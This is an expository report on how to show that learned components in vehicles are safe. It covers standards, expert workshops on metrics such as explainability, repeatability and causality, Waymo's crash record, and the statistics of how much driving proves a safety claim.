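# Safety metrics for machine-learning components in vehicles: explainability, repeatability and causal inference

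## Learned components in vehicles and what counts as safety evidence

Vehicles have contained software for decades, and for most of that time programmers wrote all of it by hand. Newer driver-assistance and automated-driving functions also contain learned components, such as pedestrian detectors or driving policies that choose steering and speed, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Many are deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to reduce a "loss", a score of the network's errors on a collection of examples. The final weights determine what the component does on the road.

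Engineers disagree about what to measure to show that a learned component is safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report on machine learning in systems whose failure can cause serious harm, defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. In this field, a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Every system carries some risk, so a safety claim always requires evidence that the risk stays below that level.

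### A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

Emergency braking for pedestrians is a small example that shows most of the difficulties. A forward-facing camera takes pictures, a learned detector checks them for people, and the car brakes if it is about to hit someone. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an open-source version, SMIRK, which adds a radar to the camera, and published its complete safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers insist that nobody should put it in a real vehicle.

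When the radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code calculates how long the car will take to reach it if both keep moving as they are. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network that draws boxes around anything it classifies as a person. If it finds one, a second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. A few hand-written rules then screen out physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes all these checks.

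The detector in this chain can miss a pedestrian, or it can mistake a traffic cone for one and cause "ghost braking". Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but also the more controllable one, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has no chance to counteract a sudden emergency stop. Making the detector more sensitive tends to reduce missed pedestrians but increase ghost braking. In a vehicle without a driver ready to take over, no one can brake for a missed pedestrian.

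### What training changes

For ordinary software, engineers write down what a component must do and then check the code against that description. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that the car industry's main safety standard assumes such a description exists, but a learned component has only a training set instead. They asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules can capture part of the answer, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and engineers can use them to filter out false alarms. But there is evidence that rules define human categories only partially and that examples have to supply the rest. This is also why engineers may need a learned component for the task.

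Examples are an incomplete specification, however many there are. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 simulated scenes of people crossing or walking along a road, using eight human figures and systematically varying speed, angle and distance. Real streets present far more combinations. The National Academies note that safety in the untested cases rests on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

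A learned component can therefore fail even when nothing is broken. A detector can miss a person although the camera and processor work and the program has no bug. The National Academies trace such errors to several sources. Distance, darkness or fog can make the image ambiguous. The training data may have gaps, or a human annotator may have drawn a box in the wrong place. Training also favours common situations over rare ones, though dangerous situations are often rare. And the network may rely on a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that does not reflect a causal relation and may not hold in use. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on the stripes of a crossing.

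Inspecting the network's internals does not reveal these weaknesses. The network clearly extracts informative features from images, but it is so hard to determine how it defines and delimits them that the National Academies call it impossible to check the internals for gaps and errors. Salay and colleagues also note that training is unstable. Retraining on the same data can produce different weights, and a slight change to the data can rearrange the internal structure arbitrarily. An assessor who has examined one version may be able to reuse little of that work for the next.

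### Modular systems and end-to-end models

How much of this matters depends on where the learned component is used. In a modular system, separate parts perceive the surroundings, plan a path and control the vehicle. The National Academies reproduce a typical architecture whose perception part has eight vision components. These components feed modules that combine sensor data and locate the vehicle. An end-to-end model replaces most or all of these parts with one network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Salay and colleagues cite a 2016 network that produced steering commands without separate stages for lane detection or path planning.

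Whether a system is modular or end-to-end affects what engineers can measure. A modular system has a pedestrian detector with its own output, so an engineer can count its misses and apply hand-written checks to that output. An end-to-end model may have no separate output for pedestrians, so the engineer has to judge from the steering and braking whether it detected one. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning, because safety assessment relies on a stable hierarchy of parts that people can examine one at a time. Modularity still does not guarantee safety, because many safety violations appear only when the whole system runs, as Borg and colleagues observe, drawing on earlier research.

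### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers harm from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen, and how able the driver is to prevent harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A faulty memory chip that corrupts camera images falls under this standard.

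ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that arises because a function is not good enough for the situation it meets. For example, a detector may overlook a man in a dark coat at dusk even though every part works as designed. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter those that remain. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

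*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in road vehicles, and ISO already lists it for revision. Which documents apply depends on the function. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a learned component that estimates a battery's state of charge needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A component that uses a camera, lidar or radar also needs ISO 21448, so all three apply to the pedestrian detector.

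### Why code review and code coverage say little

ISO 26262 was developed around hand-written programs. Its first edition listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. Salay and colleagues reviewed the list and found that about 40 percent of the unit-level techniques do not apply to learned components at all. For instance, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes helps people spot bugs in code, but it has no counterpart in a set of weights. A tester can still inject faults by breaking connections in a network, and can try extreme inputs without knowing what is inside it. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting.

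Reading a neural network's code is of limited use because the code is short and generic. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A well-trained detector and a copy with random weights run the same program, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by reading it. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run, is also of limited use. Nearly every line runs on the first image, so coverage is close to 100% whether or not the detector can recognise a child. Researchers have proposed measuring "neuron coverage", the share of a network's units that the tests activate. This gives some idea of how varied the test images are, but a network can activate all its units and still give wrong answers.

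Mathematical proof is also of limited use, so most safety evidence has to come from testing. The National Academies judged in 2025 that methods for verifying neural networks were orders of magnitude behind current perception models, since researchers benchmark these methods on small image collections. A proof also needs a precise property to prove, and it is unclear how to state "this image contains a car" in terms of pixels.

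### Metrics, acceptance criteria and safety cases

Test results become safety evidence only when somebody connects them to harm. A safety metric is a measured quantity a developer offers as evidence that the risk of harm is acceptable. Average accuracy on a public benchmark measures general performance. The share of pedestrians a detector misses within 50 metres is a better candidate for a safety metric, because a miss at that range can contribute to an identified hazard. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk or performance a developer must show before releasing the function. SMIRK's criteria include 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres, at most 7 percent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres, and no more than one false alarm per thousand images.

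Such figures look alarming by the standards of conventional safety engineering. George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the 2025 report, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, but safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. The committee thought statistical learning alone was unlikely to close that gap, and concluded that designers must build systems that tolerate uncertain perception, for example by slowing down when the detector cannot identify an object.

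The comparison is loose because an error in one image does not by itself mean that the brakes fail. SMIRK processes ten images a second, and a further criterion requires that, in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If it misses 7 percent of images and the misses fall at random, the chance of at most one miss in five is 0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 96 percent, so the detector would meet the miss-rate criterion but fail this one. The chance of missing all five would be 0.07⁵, less than two in a million. Real misses are not random, however. A coat that blends into a hedge in one image will probably still blend in a tenth of a second later, so long runs of misses are far more likely than they would be if misses were random.

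Any such figure holds only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which a function should work. SMIRK's ODD covers only rural single-lane asphalt roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even for such a small ODD, SMIRK's safety case draws on 34 separate items, from the hazard-based requirements to the log of erroneous behaviour.

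### Repeatability, determinism, explainability and faithfulness

Three proposed metrics, determinism, repeatability and reproducibility, are easily confused. Determinism means that the same input and internal state always give exactly the same output. Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone tests the same model again under the same conditions. A detector that returns identical boxes for a stored image every time is deterministic, but a car using it may still brake at slightly different distances in ten drives at the same dummy, because the light and camera noise vary a little. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when testers deliberately change something, such as the laboratory, the hardware or the training run. A detector can do well on all three metrics and still be wrong, for example by missing the same child on every run.

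Explainability is the degree to which people can be given a correct and usable account of why a model produced an output. It depends on the audience, since an account that helps a network's developer may be useless to a safety assessor. Some researchers reserve the word for explanations produced after the fact and call a model "interpretable" if it is transparent by design, but Pavlitska and colleagues follow the standards in using "explainability" more broadly. Faithfulness is a narrower test of whether the explanation reflects what the model computed. A heat map that highlights a pedestrian's outline looks convincing, but if the network relied on the crossing's stripes, the map is unfaithful and will mislead an assessor who trusts it.

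These properties attract attention because test scores are incomplete evidence of safety, and more testing cannot fully fix that. To estimate how a detector will handle unfamiliar objects, engineers must assume that the unfamiliar objects in their tests resemble those it will meet later. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before release. Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project argues its own case for safety instead of meeting a list of required scores. It is therefore still an open question which measurable properties would justify trusting such a component with lives. Good driving outcomes may be enough, or the evidence may also need to include explanations, repeatable behaviour, or proof that the detector responds to a person and not to whatever usually surrounds one.

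## Which properties experts propose to measure

Between 2019 and 2023, research agencies in the United States and Europe held four workshops on how to test automated vehicles, and a Swedish team interviewed engineers who work with learned components. Most participants wanted common measures, but they seldom agreed on which ones. Most of their proposals concerned the behaviour of the whole vehicle. They raised explainability later and in vaguer terms. They usually used "repeatable" to describe the tests rather than the model, and they barely mentioned causality.

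### The workshops and interviews

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods but does not regulate vehicles, ran three of the workshops. In June 2019 over 110 people from industry, universities, safety organisations and government met for two days at its campus in Maryland. *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) describes panels followed by group discussions of set questions, such as whether safety is a property of a system, a component or a behaviour.

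NIST held the next workshop online in March 2022, with separate sessions on safety, artificial intelligence, sensors, communications and cybersecurity. *Workshop Report* (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, 2022) summarises the panels and group discussions. A third workshop, also online, drew over 600 people in September 2023. More than 40 percent came from industry, about 20 percent from universities and about 17 percent from the federal government. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) lists the participants' comments by topic, without ranking them. It also reports that NIST held more than 60 individual interviews and four focus groups in the 2022 round.

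The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, hosted the European workshop online in March 2022, and 36 people from 12 countries attended. Participants heard 14 talks and posted questions and answers on a shared online board, according to *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). The six organisers and six of the speakers then wrote a longer paper, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024). It describes the workshop as involving "21 expert academics", but the 21 people on the workshop's published list include the organisers, two crash investigators, a government vehicle tester and a speaker from the car-parts maker Valeo.

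The Swedish study covered narrower questions. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they specify training data and runtime monitors. Two were academics, and the rest worked at five companies whose products ranged from cars to telephone networks and industrial cameras. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a learned component in use and flags or blocks outputs that should not be trusted, as SMIRK's second network does when an image differs too much from the training data.

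### Measuring the vehicle or the component

Many participants in 2019 wanted to measure the whole system's performance, whatever the metric. They thought component measurements were necessary but not sufficient. Their suggestions included the distance to other road users, time to collision, hard braking, harm to things outside the vehicle, and performance compared with a human driver. For vehicles already on the road, they added crashes, near-crashes and traffic violations. A tester can record all of these without knowing whether the vehicle contains a neural network.

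Two more elaborate proposals also judge the vehicle from outside. The US road-safety regulator was developing an "instantaneous safety metric", which calculates every position that each nearby vehicle could reach from a given moment by braking, accelerating or steering. If the positions open to two vehicles never overlap, they cannot collide. The situation is critical if the other vehicles could act in a way that makes a collision unavoidable for the automated car, and imminent if every action open to them leads to contact. The full calculation needs simplifying because the number of possible inputs is infinite. The other proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, came from Intel's driving-technology company Mobileye. It defines safe driving as obeying formal rules, such as always keeping a safe following distance, and each country can adjust the rules' parameters.

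Even these outside measures are hard to keep up to date for learned components. Engineers typically correct a neural network by training it on new data, and participants noted that the effect on the rest of its behaviour is unclear. For example, a detector retrained to recognise wheelchairs might become worse at recognising cyclists, although it had passed the cyclist test. Greer and colleagues list as an open question whether each update requires a complete retest.

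The 2022 panel on artificial intelligence, which included speakers from the robotaxi company Cruise and the Toyota Research Institute, discussed how difficult it is to break vehicle-level safety measures down into measures and tests for components. Suppose a developer accepts one serious collision with a pedestrian in a certain number of miles. Someone must then work out how many missed detections that allows, which depends on how long each miss lasts, how fast the car is travelling and whether another sensor detects the person. The panel on safety faced a similar problem, since some metrics are too general to test and others too specific to apply everywhere. Some participants in the safety discussion group doubted that any credible test could meaningfully quantify safety. They preferred tests tied to particular uses, and the group agreed that a baseline standard would be better than none.

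By 2023 the proposals for components had become more concrete. Participants in the perception session asked for minimum requirements on delay, false alarms and missed detections. They also wanted standards to specify results, such as detecting a stop sign 20 metres away, instead of particular sensors. At the same workshop, David Agnew of the engineering company Dataspeed proposed judging the whole vehicle against human drivers. Americans drive about 73 million miles for each road death, and he suggested a target of 730 million for automated vehicles, or 90 percent fewer deaths per mile. A stop-sign test is quick but gives no estimate of deaths. Measuring that harm directly takes an enormous amount of driving.

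### Repeatable tests and repeatable models

In 2019 a panel of developers, including speakers from Waymo, Ford, General Motors and Uber, asked for "standardized and repeatable" metrics that would work in both simulation and physical tests. These requirements apply to the measurement, so a repeatable metric can still accurately record the behavior of an erratic driving policy.

The 2022 sensor panel also noted that weather, road surfaces, signs and signal lights can all confuse a perception system, and that none of them had a standard definition for testing. It suggested that defining these variables and their ranges would make sensor systems more repeatable and reliable. NIST has since worked on simulated test environments, partly because they let researchers rerun a scenario and change it in a controlled way. Participants in 2023 warned that simulations may not uncover every problem.

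One of the European organisers' research questions was whether the behaviour of the learned component itself is repeatable and reproducible, both in controlled environments and on real roads. Kriston and colleagues do not answer this question in their conclusions from the workshop. They concentrate on the limits of physical testing, which cannot cover every real situation, and warn that the situations an automated vehicle finds difficult may differ from those that are difficult for people.

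Repeating a test exactly also encourages developers to design for that test. Participants in 2019 suggested varying some parameters, and the European workshop discussed randomised tests. Varying the conditions makes it harder to tell whether a different result comes from the vehicle or the test, so testers need to record the conditions precisely and repeat some runs unchanged.

One suggestion from 2023 was to describe the learned component's decision boundaries statistically and combine them with deterministic fail-safes. An engineer would then accept that a detector is right only with a certain probability, but would require the backup to respond the same way every time.

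### Explainability without an agreed definition

Greer and colleagues record no proposal in 2019 to measure the explainability of learned components. Three years later, the discussion group on artificial intelligence observed that the industry was using "transparency", "explainability" and "predictability" without consistent definitions, and it asked NIST to supply them. Without them, a supplier may call a detector explainable because it produces heat maps, while the carmaker expects an explanation of why it fails at dusk. The group thought NIST should define units and test methods but leave acceptance criteria to others, perhaps legislators, insurers and risk assessors.

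A stronger idea in the 2023 lists is that certification could require an explanation of how an AI system works and why it is safer. In contrast, another suggestion is that NIST could take an existing system and evaluate its metrics independently of the model's details. Another entry is a request for standard metrics "to mathematically articulate what is safe or unsafe", with no formula or threshold given. Schlenoff and colleagues report these as separate contributions and do not try to reconcile them.

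The European workshop gave explanations a more limited role. Developers can use them to improve a system, but Kriston and colleagues concluded that in testing they may only be suitable for checking that a vehicle passed for the right reason. For example, a car might pass a test because it braked for the moving platform under a pedestrian dummy, not for the dummy itself. A faithful explanation could reveal that the car might not brake for a real person. The workshop also concluded that crash investigators need a different vocabulary of explanations from the one developers and regulators use.

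Somebody has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues find no standard framework for evaluating explanations and say it is unclear how a regulator would set minimum requirements. They also warn that explanations could increase automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily.

With ordinary software, engineers can trace how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails. In the Swedish interviews, however, four of the ten interviewees had no explanation of how the model worked and could see only its inputs and outputs. One, who worked on automated driving, could not tell whether an error came from classifying an object, planning the path or carrying out the plan, partly because the supplier did not want to disclose the details. Better explanation methods would not solve that problem unless the carmaker also obtained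 access to the model.

### Few proposals on causality

Speakers at the NIST workshops said little about measuring causality. The closest was Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT and OpenAI, who argued in a 2023 talk that making models more robust requires understanding and controlling how data influences their decisions. He suggested changing how a model processes particular signals and concepts. This would be relevant to spurious correlations, such as a detector's reliance on the stripes of a crossing, but it is a research direction and not yet a metric.

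Fernández Llorca and colleagues list "lack of causality", along with unpredictability and opacity, among the characteristics that distinguish AI from earlier vehicle technology. The phrase is in their introduction, where they cite an earlier paper that some of them co-wrote, so it is not a finding of the workshop. They later call for methods that provide "robust causal explanations", because current visual explanations of neural networks have limited explanatory power, but they do not say how to score such explanations.

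Experts also propose measuring robustness, meaning how well a model copes with small or unfamiliar changes. In one case, a model predicted the paths of several road users sensibly, but it predicted a collision when researchers shifted one road user's observed past path by less than five centimetres. Testers can count such failures without knowing their cause. The count shows that the model is fragile, but not which relationship it has failed to learn.

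The National Academies committee also argued for a causal basis and for research on the gaps it had found in verification and in testing with unfamiliar objects.

### Training data and confidence

The Swedish interviewees raised two further properties, the variety of the training data and the confidence of the model. Heyn and colleagues sorted their statements into 17 challenges, several of which involve a missing measure. Six interviewees said that requirements for data variety or completeness were missing. If the only requirement is that images contain a road, the person collecting them does not know what kind of road is needed. An instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" does not specify the share of rain, snow and darkness. One interviewee asked, "Is there a good measure of variety?"

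Many models attach a confidence score to each output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. A runtime monitor could block every output below a certain score, but five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for such checks and were unsure how confidence relates to correct behaviour. For example, a detector may assign 90 percent confidence to each detection in a group when a third of them are wrong. Stricter monitoring will also reject some correct detections along with the wrong ones, and it uses computing power, which is scarce in a car.

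Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing these models. One pointed out that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but has no equivalent for software. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, so this complaint is partly out of date.

The workshops support the concern about data. The 2022 panel on artificial intelligence said it was hard to trace a failure to a gap in the original training set. Kriston and colleagues recommend auditing training data as well as running physical tests, and note that standard test dummies lack the features of different social groups. Passing every dummy test therefore doesn't show that a car detects all kinds of people equally well.

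The table compares what each group proposed or asked for. A dash marks a property that did not feature among its main points.

| Property | Greer and colleagues, 2019 workshop | Schlenoff and colleagues, 2022 workshop | Schlenoff and colleagues, 2023 workshop | Kriston and colleagues and Fernández Llorca and colleagues, Europe | Heyn and colleagues, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour and outcomes | Main focus, including crashes and near-crashes | Metrics other than miles driven | Human death rate as a benchmark | Physical tests necessary but insufficient | — |
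| Component performance | Necessary but insufficient | Hard to derive from vehicle-level measures | Limits on delay, misses and false alarms | Unclear how to combine components | Unclear metrics for runtime monitors |
| Repeatability | Of the metrics | Of sensor systems | Of simulated tests | Of the learned component, as an open question | — |
| Explainability | — | Needs a consistent definition | Possible condition of certification | Check that a pass had the right reason | Needed to understand failures |
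| Causal basis | — | — | — | Call for causal explanations | — |
| Training data | Retraining may require new tests | Failures hard to trace to data gaps | Broader and more diverse datasets | Audits of training data | No agreed measure of variety |

### How far to trust these samples

None of these groups is a representative sample of experts, because people chose to attend the workshops or organisers invited them. The published accounts seldom count how many people supported an idea. Greer and colleagues, for example, write of "many" or "some" attendees. An entry in the 2023 workshop's lists may come from a single person, so the request for explanations in certification is not evidence that the workshop's 600 participants endorsed the idea.

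Organisers also influenced what participants discussed. Before the 2019 workshop, participants received summaries of four published proposals, including Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Intel and Mobileye were partners in the event, and an Intel Mobileye employee moderated the panel on new methods and helped to write the report. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety may still be a good model, but its prominence at the workshop is weak evidence of independent support. The European organisers also chose their themes of explainability, cybersecurity and fairness in advance, so the attention to explainability does not show that experts would have put it first unprompted.

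The Swedish study is the smallest but the most explicit about its method. Two researchers coded the interviews independently, and two others did a second round of coding to reduce bias. The team deliberately chose people with different roles, which helps to uncover different kinds of problems but makes it hard to estimate how common they are. The 13 people who discussed the preliminary themes all belonged to one research project, and three of them had also been interviewed.

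Agreement between separate groups deserves more weight than any single list. The 2022 panel and the European workshop both struggled to relate component measurements to vehicle safety, and the Swedish engineers had a similar problem when they tried to set conditions for their monitors. There is no comparable agreement on explainability as a metric, and even less on causality.

### Four positions on what to measure

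Participants in 2019 described two basic approaches to assessing safety. A statistical assessment tracks vehicles over millions of miles and extrapolates from the safety violations observed. It works reasonably well for common risks but can badly underestimate rare, severe ones. A rule-based assessment defines safe behaviour in advance and tests vehicles against that definition. It can cover events that have not happened yet, but only if someone has anticipated them.

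The underlying disagreement is about whether numbers alone can show that a vehicle is safe. Some engineers accept a good enough driving record as proof. Others regard any record as a sample of past situations, and want evidence from the design that explains why the vehicle should also cope with new ones.

Experts disagree about what to measure and hold four positions. The first is that driving outcomes are what matters, however the software reaches its decisions. The other three concern what happens inside the software. The second is that explanations should count as safety evidence. The third is that repeatable behaviour comes first, because a test result means little if the next run may differ. The fourth is that the relationships a component has learned need a causal basis.

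## The view that driving outcomes are the measure that counts

Supporters of this view argue that safety engineering exists to prevent deaths and injuries. If cars with learned components hurt fewer people than the cars they replace, keeping them off the road until someone can explain their networks would lead to avoidable deaths. Society already judges human drivers by results. An examiner watches a learner drive for a short time, without asking how the learner's brain recognises a pedestrian. After that, police and insurers look at the driver's crashes, claims and traffic offences.

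The same reasoning applies to causality. Suppose engineers show that one detector responds to the human figure and another relies partly on the stripes of a pedestrian crossing, yet cars with the second detector hit fewer people in every condition they encounter. On the outcome view, the second detector is safer, and knowing what each detector responds to matters only if it eventually prevents crashes, for instance by helping engineers predict a street where the second will fail.

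The comparison with a driving test has a weakness, though. An examiner can judge a person from a short test because people see in much the same way. If a learner stops for a woman in a red coat, the examiner can assume they would also stop for a man in a brown one. Nobody can assume this of a neural network, so judging one takes a much longer driving record.

Few people judge automated vehicles by driving outcomes alone, but several argue mainly from the crash record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in 2026 that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He asked for "progress, not perfection". NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, also bases its argument on crash comparisons. David Agnew's target of 730 million miles per death, from the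 2023 NIST workshop, is another outcome measure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the longest driverless record, but it decides whether new software is "safe enough" through a safety case before release and uses crash data afterwards to check that process.

### The crash record of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human count of injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have had about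 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while Waymo's cars had about three.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result by another method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving their self-driving cars to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of 736 crashes and kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They compared this record with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

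| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
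| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo are calculated from its approximate crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. They cover only chance variation and would not reveal an error in the human rate. IIHS's judgements about which crashes to keep are subjective, and its rates still depend on mileage that Waymo supplies.

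The size of the benefit varies by city and by type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, when about 404 were expected, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, when 169 were expected. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, had already found the largest reduction at intersections after 56.7 million miles.

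Critics can also question the baseline. The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". The human fleet also includes old cars, so the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle.

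This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the city streets where they operate, but it does not extend to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not give crash rates. Freeways are also missing from these comparisons, although Scanlon, McMurry and three other Waymo employees (2025) have published human freeway crash rates for future use in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

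A good fleet record is also weak evidence about the performance of any one learned component. If the pedestrian detector misses someone, there may still be no collision, because another sensor detects the person or the person steps back.

### How many miles without a death are enough

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be no safer than human drivers. Suppose it has driven n miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of n miles in a row without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

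e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If vehicles drive n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that their death rate is below about 3/n per mile, but not that it is zero. At any rate above that bound, a record with no deaths would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, without a death. If there is one death, the 3 in this calculation becomes about 4.74, and the distance rises to about 431 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*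 gives NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a rate below that with the same confidence would take about 294 million miles without a death.

A more ambitious claim needs far more driving. To confirm Agnew's target of one death in 730 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 2.2 billion miles without a death. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the test would take over ten years.

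Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles they studied. That puts the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles, over five times the national death rate. They also counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same places, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 such crashes on average, with about a one in three chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that the cars prevent deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and includes them among crashes with serious injuries.

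The method needs far fewer miles for serious injuries. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

### What an average can hide

Even a precise average can hide a group of people at much higher risk. For example, 10,000 pedestrians might pass in front of a detector, 9,500 by day and 500 wearing dark clothing at night. If it detects 97 percent of the first group (9,215) and 57 percent of the second (285), its overall detection rate is 95 percent.

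The detector misses 285 people by day and 215 at night. The night group makes up 5 percent of the pedestrians but 43 percent of the misses, and each person in it is about 14 times as likely to be missed as a person in the day group. Retraining could make this worse while raising the overall detection rate. If daytime detection rose to 98 percent and night-time detection fell to 40 percent, the overall rate would be 95.1 percent. The overall rate also depends on where the car is used. In a district where half the pedestrians wear dark clothing at night, the original detector would detect only 77 percent of pedestrians.

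The usual remedy is to split the metric by the conditions in the ODD, such as light, weather and distance, and set a minimum for each. An assessor would then see 97 and 57 percent and could forbid night driving. But the split has to include the condition that matters. If testers record day and night but not clothing, the results for the 500 people in dark coats are averaged into those for a larger night-time group.

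Some misses also do more harm than others. Failing to detect a child two metres from the bumper is worse than failing to detect a man on the far pavement. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues (2024), in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, describe a "safety score" for military systems that adapts ordinary accuracy. Experts rate how bad each kind of outcome is: a correct detection, a correct rejection, a false alarm or a miss. They divide each rating by the sum of all four to get the outcome's weight. Werner and colleagues suggest tying the weights to the severity categories in a US military safety standard, so that they depend less on personal opinion.

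In the example above, suppose a night-time miss counts three times as much as a daytime one, because the driver also notices the person later and the car hits at higher speed. The weighted misses total 285 for the day and 645 for the night, so night-time pedestrians, who are 5 percent of all pedestrians, account for 69 percent of the expected harm. The factor of three is a judgement, and a different factor could change how two detectors rank, so developers should publish the unweighted counts as well.

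### From a missed pedestrian to a limit for the vehicle

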